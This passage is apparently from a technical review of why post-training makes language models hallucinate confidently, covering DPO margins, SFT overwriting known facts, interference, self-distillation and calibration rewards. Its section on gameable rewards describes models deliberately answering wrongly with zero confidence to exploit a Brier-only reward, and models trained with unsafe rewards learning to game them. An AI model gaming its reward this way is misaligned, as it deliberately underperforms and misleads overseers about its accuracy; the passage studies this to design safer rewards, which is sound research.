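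Larger margins don't reliably come with a higher number of confident errors either. Between epochs 8 and 10 of standard DPO, the margin between the top two tokens kept widening while the number of confident errors fell by 272. Training on HH-RLHF produced much smaller margins than training on UltraFeedback, the usual dataset, but more confident errors (1,718 versus 1,630).

Qwen3-8B is the hardest case for the theory to explain. When Huang and colleagues trained it with DPO, the gap between its top two tokens stayed near 2.2 and did not keep growing, and the cap made no real difference. Yet in their main comparison, the released Qwen3-8B assistant made 35 times as many confident errors as its base model, the largest increase among the five models. Most of that increase must have come from something other than runaway DPO margins.

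## The view that fine-tuning overwrites facts the model already knew

Preference optimisation can't explain the fourfold rise in Tülu 3's confident errors during SFT, because SFT came first. The example responses used in SFT often contain facts the base model never learned. According to a second view, training the model to reproduce those facts damages its knowledge of facts it already knew.

### Models learn new facts late, and errors follow

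Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, designed the experiment that most later work builds on. They first had to find out what their model knew. Their method, SliCK, puts each question to the model many times, with different worked examples in the prompt, and sorts the questions into four categories:

| Category | What the model does before fine-tuning |
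|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its top answer is right every time |
| MaybeKnown | Its top answer is right some of the time |
| WeaklyKnown | Its top answer is never right, but random sampling sometimes produces the right one |
| Unknown | It never produces the right answer |

They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its errors on other questions rose roughly linearly as it learned them. Unknown facts that the model had not yet learned did little harm.

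It makes sense that the model learns unknown facts slowly, because it has to memorise each one separately. From a known fact, it only has to learn the required answer format, which it also learns from every other training example. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* derives this for a simplified memory, in which anything the new facts have in common affects every stored association at once, while each of n new facts contributes to its own association with a weight of only 1/n.

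This suggests two easy precautions, stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the data. Another option is to relabel those facts "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues concluded that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches them to use it more efficiently. However, they tested only one model.

### What happens to facts left out of training

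Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt the experiment to separate learning the task from learning new facts. They used short questions generated from Wikipedia data, such as which country a place is in or what language a book was written in. The training set had 8,000 each of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts. They kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training to test whether the model would still get them right. None of these facts can be worked out from the others.

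Their main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first one or two passes through the data, it learned the question format, and accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Held-out accuracy then fell to 78% as the model began to learn the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned 95% of them. When the researchers trained on the known facts alone, held-out accuracy stayed stable, ending at 96%, so fine-tuning itself didn't cause the drop.

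Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, followed the same pattern. Their held-out accuracy fell to about 85%, compared with 95% to 97% without the unknown facts.

These figures probably understate the damage, because they cover only the facts the model knew best. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell from 64% to 43% in the smallest model and by 18 to 19 points in the two larger ones. MaybeKnown facts made up about a third of the questions the researchers sorted, so they are a large part of what a model knows.

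WeaklyKnown facts showed the opposite pattern. The small model got about 16% of them right before fine-tuning and 14% after standard SFT, but only 4% or 5% after training on known facts alone. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on facts the model knows well makes it harder for the model to recall those it knows weakly. The category is small (5% of the pool), but the result is a reason not to assume that filtered training data is harmless.

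### New names that resemble old ones

Why should learning about one place damage what a model knows about another? One possibility is that the model is running out of room, so that new facts displace old ones. Another is interference, in which an update meant for one subject also changes the answers for similar subjects. (The rival explanation, that fine-tuning teaches models to answer whether or not they know, predicts similar damage from any unknown facts.)

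Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations with invented places, each assigned to a real country. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and the others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned every invented fact.

With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the loss was 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the countries with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

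They also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The similarity column gives the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of these names and of real cities before fine-tuning. A value of 1 means the representations point in the same direction.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost at 10,000 facts |
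|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, since the amount of forgetting follows a similarity that existed before training began.

Kaplan and colleagues call this similarity semantic, which may be the wrong word, since "Bergadena" has no meaning and shares only fragments of spelling with the names of real cities. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the effects of wording and meaning separately, though for whole tasks rather than names. They trained a model on a reasoning task containing new facts about made-up people, then tested it on variants of the task. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points on variants with similar wording, whether or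 not the meaning was the same, and by 6 to 7 points on variants with different wording.

The evidence against the capacity explanation is weaker. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would be at least 3 billion bits for Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model. Recording which of roughly 200 countries a place is in takes about 8 bits, so a million such facts need about 8 million bits, or less than 0.3% of that capacity. The results with random identifiers show that this model had room for them, but not what happens in a model with no spare capacity.

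Marek and colleagues studied models with little spare capacity. They trained a tiny model (6 million parameters) on 17,000 tokens of English and Spanish text per parameter. The model then couldn't get better at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with a penalty designed to prevent forgetting. When trained on only 20 tokens per parameter, it could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English. A lack of spare capacity can therefore cause forgetting too, at least in small models trained for a very long time.

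### Bergadena and Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference by treating the model's factual memory as a single matrix, W. Each subject x has a key kₓ, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and each possible answer y has an output direction u_y. Every stored fact adds one term to the matrix:

W = Σₓ u_f(x) kₓᵀ

Here f(x) is the stored answer for subject x. To answer a question, the model computes a score for each candidate and returns the highest:

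s_y(x) = u_yᵀ W kₓ

In practice, the keys for different subjects overlap, so retrieving the answer for one subject also retrieves a little of the answers for others. This interference would not occur if the keys were all at right angles to each other.

Now the model trains on a new fact with subject j and answer a. One step of ordinary training changes the matrix by

ΔW = η (u_a − ū) kⱼᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The step moves the scores away from the model's current guess and towards the right answer. Its effect on an old subject h is

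change in s_y(h) = η ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨kⱼ, k_h⟩

The first factor depends on the answers. The second, the overlap between the two keys, determines how much of the change reaches the old fact.

Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, and the model initially gives Italy a probability of 0.9 and Greece 0.1. For simplicity, suppose also that η is 1, every vector has length 1, and the two countries' directions are at right angles. The step adds 0.9 to Bergadena's score for Greece and subtracts 0.9 from its score for Italy. If Milan's key overlaps with Bergadena's by 0.7, Milan's score for Greece rises by 0.63 and its score for Italy drops by 0.63. If Italy was ahead by 1 for Milan before the step, Greece is now ahead by 0.26, and the model gets Milan wrong. If the new place had been a random identifier whose key overlapped with Milan's by only 0.1, Italy would still be ahead by 0.82.

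With many new facts, some push Milan towards Greece and others towards Peru or Japan, and much of this cancels out. What remains depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, which Kaplan and colleagues call S:

probability of forgetting h ≈ g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where m is the old fact's margin (how far its answer leads the runner-up), d is the number of dimensions in a key, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should therefore increase with the number of new facts, with their overlap and with the learning rate, and it should be worse for facts with small margins. The heavier losses among MaybeKnown facts fit this, assuming that their margins are smaller.

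The researchers present the formula as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, not how much. But it can rank the conditions incorrectly if the measured similarities are taken at face value. Random identifiers had an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities, so a million of them give an S of at least 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, because no squared overlap exceeds 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the identifiers, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places.

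This is probably because much of the 0.45 similarity is common to all keys. In the simplified memory of *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, this common part does little harm when the new answers are spread over the whole range of possible answers, because the updates made through it largely cancel. The invented places were spread about evenly over countries. If this explanation is right, only the overlap specific to city-like names would matter, and the raw similarity scores exaggerate the overlap of the random identifiers.

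### Limiting the outputs instead of the weights

An obvious way to protect old facts is to keep the weights close to where they started. In the memory model, though, the size of an update is

‖ΔW‖ = η ‖u_a − ū‖ ‖kⱼ‖

A penalty on weight change doesn't take Milan's key into account. The Bergadena update and the random-identifier update can be equally large, and the penalty then treats them alike, although only one of them damages the model's knowledge of Milan. A stronger penalty protects that knowledge by making it harder for the model to learn anything.

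Self-distillation limits changes in the model's output probabilities instead. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy of it as the "teacher". They then trained the model on all 16,000 facts with the loss

loss = task loss + λ τ² KL( softmax(z_T / τ) ‖ softmax(z / τ) )

where z_T and z are the logits of the teacher and of the model in training, and the KL term is an average over token positions. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ was 0.5, and a value below 1 makes the comparison concentrate on the likeliest tokens. Half the training facts were known ones, many of them presumably about real places, so an update that spilled over onto places like Milan would tend to raise the penalty.

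Held-out accuracy ended at 91%, about 2 points below its peak, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts. A teacher snapshot frozen before any fine-tuning hasn't learned the question format and slows learning, while one frozen after more than one pass protects the old facts less well.

The model can learn a new fact even while being penalised for departing from a teacher that doesn't know it. With λ and τ both equal to 1, the loss on a single new fact is lowest when the model gives the new answer a probability of (1 + q)/2, where q is the teacher's probability for it. If the teacher gives Greece 0.1, the model settles at 0.55, which is enough to make Greece the top answer. With τ at 0.5, it settles at about 0.63 if the teacher is certain of one wrong answer. Plain SFT keeps pushing the probability towards 1, much as DPO keeps widening its margins. Self-distillation might therefore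 leave a model less confident in its newest facts, but Kaplan and colleagues did not measure calibration.

An experiment with 10,000 name-like places tested which part of the penalty reduces forgetting. Applying the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced forgetting to about 3 points. Applying it to 76 random tokens left forgetting at about 10 points, the same as with plain SFT. Reducing forgetting seems to depend on preserving the balance between plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece.

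The methods that act on the weights did much worse in the main experiment, even at their best settings:

| Method | Held-out facts kept | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Penalty on distance from a snapshot's weights | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

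Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes most heavily in the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. This method normally needs data from those tasks, but nobody outside the developer has Qwen's pretraining data, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated importance from a sample of the known training facts. A better estimate might have helped. Raising the penalty increased held-out accuracy to 87%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts.

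LoRA is thought to learn less and forget less than full fine-tuning. Here it forgot slightly less, but when Marek and colleagues trained a small model on mathematical text, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

### Training only part of the model

In alignment training, the new facts are often incidental. If the aim is a polite assistant that follows instructions, it doesn't matter whether the model memorises the trivia in the examples. Developers can then update only a chosen part of the weights, θ_S, and freeze the rest:

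θ_S ← θ_S − η ∇loss

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues trained each kind of layer alone in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Weights trained | Known facts | New facts | Held-out facts |
|---|---|---|---|
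| Attention only | 94.6% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 99.7% | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| All | 99.0% | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Training only the attention layers taught the model the task almost as well and preserved the old facts, but the model learned practically no new ones. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the choice of layer affects forgetting only by changing how many new facts the model learns. Their results from training smaller groups of weights fit this conclusion, with some exceptions. Updating just the query weights, one part of attention, taught almost no new facts and still left held-out accuracy at 90%.

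In the larger 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training all the attention weights no longer prevented forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to a single type of attention weight. Presumably the attention layers of a larger model have enough capacity to memorise facts themselves.

### A test on instruction data

The training data so far has been trivia with no alignment goal, so Kaplan and colleagues also fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only in passing. They measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares each response with a reference answer. They tested factual recall on 229 questions whose answers the small model had known well before this fine-tuning.

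| Training | Responses preferred, pass 4 | Factual accuracy, end of training | Change from the peak of 86.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% | – |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points |

This result is the most relevant to alignment, but also the least certain. The highest accuracy in any of the three runs was 86.9%. Standard SFT lost 2.6 points from its starting point, or about six questions out of 229. AlpacaEval scores vary by a point or two between runs, so self-distillation's small lead there means little. But standard SFT finished about 13 questions behind self-distillation, which is harder to attribute to chance.

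Standard SFT itself reached the 86.9% peak after its third pass but fell to 80.3% after the fourth, which the researchers chose as the stopping point because of its AlpacaEval scores. A developer who watched only those scores would have chosen a model that had just lost nearly 7 points of factual accuracy, a small but clear case of over-fitting to an alignment task.

### Erased or only out of reach

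Some of the facts that fine-tuning appears to overwrite remain in the model. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, the researchers taught a transformer facts about two groups of made-up people, A and B, whose attributes came from separate lists. They then trained it on new people whose attributes all came from B's list. Recall of the facts about A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly eroded.

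During the collapse, the model's internal representations of the A facts all moved in roughly the same direction, towards B's answers, while their positions relative to each other hardly changed. Subtracting this common shift made recall of A almost perfect again. Once the model had learned the new facts individually, the shift hindered them too, and training partly reversed it.

A similar result appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a real pretrained model. Removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix, the one along which the matrix had changed most, restored most of the lost facts. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. Without this edit, the old facts came back only when the new subjects gave no hint of their answers. They never came back when the new facts were about real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer.

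The forgetting in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments may be of the more lasting kind. Their old facts resemble group B because they had the same kinds of answers as the new facts, often the same countries. In the simplified memory, group B's facts eroded slowly, and subtracting the common shift barely helped. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the held-out subjects' representations had moved relative to one another, which a common shift wouldn't cause. Nobody has yet tried removing one direction from the updates in their setup.

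Dang and colleagues propose another way for a model to lose access to facts. After training on new facts, their model paid less attention to the name in a question and relied more on the surrounding words, and the larger this change, the more errors it made. On their account, errors would then spread between questions with similar wording. The damage was worst when all the training facts of a given type, such as those about universities, were new. In that case, even a few new facts did severe harm, but mixing in known facts of the same type reduced it.

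Their remedy changes only the order of the data, putting the new facts first and saving a small set of known facts for the end. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy was higher than with the same data in random order and came close to that of a model trained on known facts alone. Accuracy also improved on types of fact missing from the final portion, which suggests that the known facts were restoring a general tendency to attend to names.

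### Where the overwriting view stops

The models in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments have at most 8 billion parameters and do not reason before answering. Dang and colleagues checked their key findings on a model with 32 billion parameters. Nobody has shown how much a far larger model forgets, or whether step-by-step reasoning would let it recover facts that it can no longer produce directly.

The questions are also short, with answers of a few words, and a remedy that preserves such answers may not preserve the model's other abilities. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three assistants with about 4 billion parameters or fewer. Scores on five general tests fell by an average of 28.1 points, largely because the models had started giving very short answers. In one test of instruction-following, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20.

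A KL penalty on the new-fact answers, similar to self-distillation, reduced the loss only to 20.6 points, while the same penalty on the model's own answers to general instructions reduced it to 2.4. This isn't a direct test of Kaplan and colleagues' method, because Shi and colleagues used a weaker penalty and a teacher with no fine-tuning on the new task. But it does show that an output penalty mostly protects the kind of output it is applied to.

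The most important restriction is Kaplan and colleagues' narrow definition of hallucination, which leaves out overconfidence and made-up answers to questions whose answers the model never knew. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied small models trained from scratch on made-up biographies. Fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted the facts stored in the feed-forward layers, as the overwriting view predicts. But during the original training, the models had already begun making overconfident predictions about people they had never encountered, as soon as they learned facts about specific individuals. Because this happened before any fine-tuning, overwriting can't have caused it.

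## The view that training rewards guessing

Overwriting explains why a model gets a fact wrong that it used to get right. It explains much less about why a model gives a date or a title instead of saying "I don't know" when it never knew the answer. A third view is that training rewards such guesses. Many example responses answer questions beyond the model's knowledge, and later stages of training give credit for right answers but none for admitting ignorance.

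### Examples the model could not have answered

John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning from human feedback. The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrates it with a training question that asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, *Solo*. If the model learned the title in pretraining, the example teaches it to answer from memory. If it didn't, it has no memory to draw on, and the example teaches it to produce a film title whenever someone asks for one, even though the answer in the example is correct. Training on wrong answers can instead teach a model to withhold information it has.

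The people who write the examples usually can't tell which case they are in, because they don't know what the model knows. Schulman saw the same problem when another model writes the examples. He saw this as a reason to use reinforcement learning, since a reward can penalise a false answer without anyone knowing beforehand which facts the model knows. Whether this works depends on the reward.

### What a guess is worth

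Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses when unsure outscores one that has the same knowledge but outputs "I don't know" in those cases. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this all-or-nothing grading. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade responses on a scale of 1 to 10, but under its instructions, "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer with some false statements.

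Taking points off for errors changes the sums. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a chance p of being right, a guess earns

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which is a slip, as its own formula yields 3.) The guess with a 30% chance now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8.

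| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 | Error costs 3 | Error costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Some exams penalize wrong answers this way, including older versions of the SAT. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold, because whether a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. They also want this scoring used in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, because they think a few separate hallucination tests won't change much while every other test rewards guessing.

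On this view, some invented answers originate in pretraining. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But a model that looked up what it could in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so these errors don't have to persist after post-training. On this account, they persist because removing them would lower the model's scores.

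This argument about incentives doesn't measure how much guessing those incentives cause, and a benchmark can affect a model only if developers train towards it or use it to choose between models. More direct evidence has to come from experiments that change only what training rewards.

### What a model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran experiments of this kind on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They reasoned that a model struggles to fit unfamiliar examples one by one, but can still lower its loss on them by learning the best single "blind guess" for the whole group:

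P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss( P, target ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

This formula does not depend on the individual question. Kang and colleagues predicted that the fine-tuned model would default to P_unf whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

One experiment trained two models on MMLU's four-option questions. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the unfamiliar questions all had B or C as their target. Both models did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards equal probabilities for all four letters, and the second's towards half B and half C.

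On TriviaQA, familiarity was measured by asking the pretrained model each question 12 times and counting the wrong answers. A model trained on the true answer to every question made up answers more often as questions became less familiar. A second model, trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, abstained more often as questions became less familiar. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" targets, but on randomly chosen questions, and its tendency to abstain was unrelated to what it knew. So the number of abstentions in the training data matters less than whether they are on unfamiliar questions.

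Their reinforcement-learning experiment comes closest to testing the argument about grading. A right answer scored 2 points and a wrong one −3. In one run, abstaining also scored −3, the same as a wrong answer, as in plain grading. In the other, it scored 0. A random guess among four options scores 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first run and worse in the second. On unfamiliar questions, the model learned to guess in the first run and to abstain in the second. Only the score for abstaining differed, so this is good evidence that plain grading can train a model to stop admitting ignorance.

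Reward models have the same weakness. If all the unfamiliar responses in a reward model's training data are true, it learns to score unfamiliar claims highly, which rewards the assistant for inventing them. Kang and colleagues avoided this by training the reward model on responses sampled from its own pretrained model. Those about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to score them lower. An assistant trained against it wrote biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for one trained against an ordinary reward model and 47% after SFT alone. For plots of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

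All these models were small and trained for a single task. The prediction was also precise only for thoroughly unfamiliar questions, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with partly familiar questions.

### Better answers, more false claims

General assistants are a more complicated case, because one long response can mix claims within the model's knowledge with claims outside it. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) scored such responses with FActScore, an automated tool that splits a text into small factual claims and reports the percentage that are correct.

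When writing biographies, the pretrained Llama 2 7B got 55% of its claims right with access to retrieved documents and 39% from memory. Yet fine-tuning on the document-aided biographies gave a slightly less accurate model (36%) than fine-tuning on the ones written from memory (38%). The gap was much wider with DPO. Training the model to prefer the document-aided biographies over its own lowered accuracy to 24%, while training it to prefer its own more accurate biographies over its less accurate ones raised it to 42%.

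The SFT difference is small for a test on 183 people. The DPO difference is large, but unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause. The document-aided biographies probably also differed in style from the unaided ones, and DPO can widen the margin between preferred and rejected responses through any difference between them.

The main experiment used Llama 2 70B and ordinary instructions with human-written responses. In the DPO stage, the fine-tuned model judged which of its own responses were better.

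| Model | Correct facts per biography | False facts per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
| SFT on human responses | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| The same, then standard DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |
| The same, then factuality-aware DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Standard training made the biographies more informative but less reliable. At both the SFT and DPO stages, false claims made up about 70% of the net increase in claims. Lin and colleagues attribute the false claims added at the DPO stage to a reward that favours long, detailed responses. The DPO model's biographies were about 22% longer than the SFT model's.

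Their remedy first has the model identify which instructions call for facts. For those, SFT uses responses sampled from the pretrained model instead of human ones. Other instructions, such as a request for a story about a pig going to the moon, keep their human responses. DPO then adds preference pairs from a second reward model, which checks claims against retrieved documents. The resulting assistant followed instructions about as well as the standard one, winning 51% of comparisons, and made 6.5 fewer false claims per biography. It tended to give less detail about obscure people.

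It was still less accurate than the pretrained model, though that model had the advantage of seeing example biographies first. On multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, the remedy made no clear difference. The remedy seems to affect how much unrequested information a model adds more than how it answers direct questions.

### When only the final answer counts

RLVR uses plain grading as its reward, so the argument applies to it directly. A model trained this way should always answer. This does not by itself explain why the model would also become sure of its answers, since it could just as well guess while giving its answer a probability of 0.3.

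A model gets more reward on average by always giving its most likely answer than by sampling answers in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose that, given what the model knows, answer A has a 0.6 probability of being right and answer B has 0.4. If the model samples its answers in those proportions, it is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, but if it always answers A, it is right with probability 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 1, while the chance that A is right stays at 0.6. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes this as post-training collapsing a model's distribution over answers onto the single most likely one.

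In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO. The model's average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Its accuracy across five sets of maths problems rose from 49% to 60%.

Whether calibration got worse depends on the measure. The ECE of the model's token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. Ma and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy and prefer a score that counts only the groups of answers in which confidence exceeds accuracy, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula this score can't exceed the ECE, but it often does, so they presumably averaged over the overconfident answers alone. For verbalised confidence, both the ECE and this score fell. But both kinds of confidence became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC fell from 0.80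 to 0.75 for token probabilities and from 0.61 to 0.53, little better than chance, for verbalised confidence.

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared RLVR with SFT on the same 500 training questions. They measured confidence as the probability of the final answer token, and left out the KL penalty, as has become common in RLVR. These are their results on CommonsenseQA for the smallest and largest models they tested:

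| Training | Accuracy, 1.7B | ECE, 1.7B | Accuracy, 8B | ECE, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released Qwen3 model) | 67.5% | 0.299 | 80.5% | 0.168 |
| SFT | 68.6% | 0.074 | 81.3% | 0.060 |
| RLVR | 73.7% | 0.244 | 83.8% | 0.148 |
| RLVR with a calibration loss | 73.7% | 0.160 | 82.4% | 0.106 |

RLVR improved accuracy more than SFT did but left the models nearly as overconfident as before. SFT made them much better calibrated. Like the fix in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, SFT trained the models to produce the correct answer letter for the same kind of questions as those in the test.

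The comparison is not entirely equivalent because the SFT models answered immediately, while the RLVR models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues found that this difference matters a great deal. When they sampled 64 responses per question from the released models, at least 94% of the answer tokens had a probability above 0.99. When they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite answer, the model switched its answer in 92% to 100% of cases and still assigned the new answer a very high probability.

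When a reasoning model reaches its answer token, it is mostly copying a conclusion it has already written. The token's probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to that answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' prediction that calibration holds for direct answers and fails after step-by-step reasoning. It also means that the model produces almost no answers with lower confidence for RLVR to reinforce.

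The calibration loss in the last row of the table acts directly on the answer token. After a wrong answer, it pushes the probabilities of the options towards an even split, and after a right answer, it keeps the probability of that answer high. This removed about a third of RLVR's calibration error on these questions. Yaldiz and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, and only on tasks with a fixed list of options.

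### Rewards for honest confidence

A more general approach asks the model to state its confidence and makes the reward depend on it. In 2025, Damani and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). As Puri and colleagues present it, the reward is

reward = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

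p · [ 1 − (1 − q)² ] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, so the model does best by stating the true chance, which gives a reward of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. When the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives a reward of 0.09, whereas claiming 90% gives 0.09 − 0.36 = −0.27.

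RLCR doesn't stop a model from guessing, but the model's stated confidence warns the user that a guess may be wrong. If the grader counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer with zero confidence, abstaining scores 0, while a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stated at 30% confidence, averages 0.09.

The RLCR reward can be derived from penalties for errors. Suppose a model takes Kalai and colleagues' test at every threshold t between 0 and 1, answering whenever t is below its stated confidence q and abstaining otherwise. If each test is weighted by 2(1 − t) and the scores are added up, a right answer earns 2q − q² in total and a wrong one −q², which is the RLCR reward. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, prove a general version, in which any non-negative weighting of the thresholds gives a reward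 that never favours misstating confidence. By stating a confidence, the model therefore decides in advance at which thresholds it would abstain, and the user can choose the threshold afterwards.

### Rewards a model can game

Small changes to the formula can ruin it. If the reward is the Brier term alone, −(q − z)², the model still maximizes its expected reward for any given answer by stating its true confidence. But an answer with a 60% chance of being correct, stated with 60% confidence, earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0. The model can therefore achieve perfect calibration and the highest possible reward by always answering wrongly with zero confidence.

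Adding a reward for correctness fixes this only if the reward is large enough. With the reward z − k(q − z)², an honest answer earns p − k·p(1 − p) on average. When k is 2 and p is 0.3, that is −0.12, and the model again earns more by failing on purpose. Tan and colleagues show that the scheme is safe only when k is at most 1, so RLCR gives calibration the largest safe weight.

Their general conditions cover any pair of functions f(c), the reward for a right answer stated with confidence c, and g(c), the reward for a wrong one:

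f′(c) / (c − 1) = g′(c) / c = h(c), with h(c) ≤ 0 everywhere and f(0) ≥ g(0)

The equality and the condition h(c) ≤ 0 together make honesty optimal. Adding f(0) ≥ g(0) ensures that, for an honest model, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward. If h is strictly negative, as in RLCR, where it is −2 for every c, honesty is the only optimal policy. For plain RLVR, h is 0, so the conditions hold only weakly, and the model earns the same expected reward whether it is honest or lies.

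Tan and colleagues report that models trained with unsafe rewards learned to game them selectively on practical datasets, while models trained with safe rewards resisted gaming.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

In theory, RLCR does not require a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Ma and colleagues argue that in practice it does, because training steps that improve one work against the other. They prove that for an overconfident model, the accuracy and calibration gradients point in partly opposite directions, provided that more confident responses are also more often right. Reinforcing right answers then also reinforces the model's confidence, which is already too high.

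An overconfident model can become better calibrated by lowering its confidence or by being right more often. However, when Ma and colleagues differentiate the calibration loss in the proof, they count only the change in confidence. Including the gain from higher accuracy would shrink the conflict and could reverse it.

Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimisation (DCPO), keeps the two goals apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker receive credit only for correctness, as in ordinary GRPO, and those after it only for calibration, through the reward

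−| q − R |, where R = λ · (share of right answers in the group) + (1 − λ) · z

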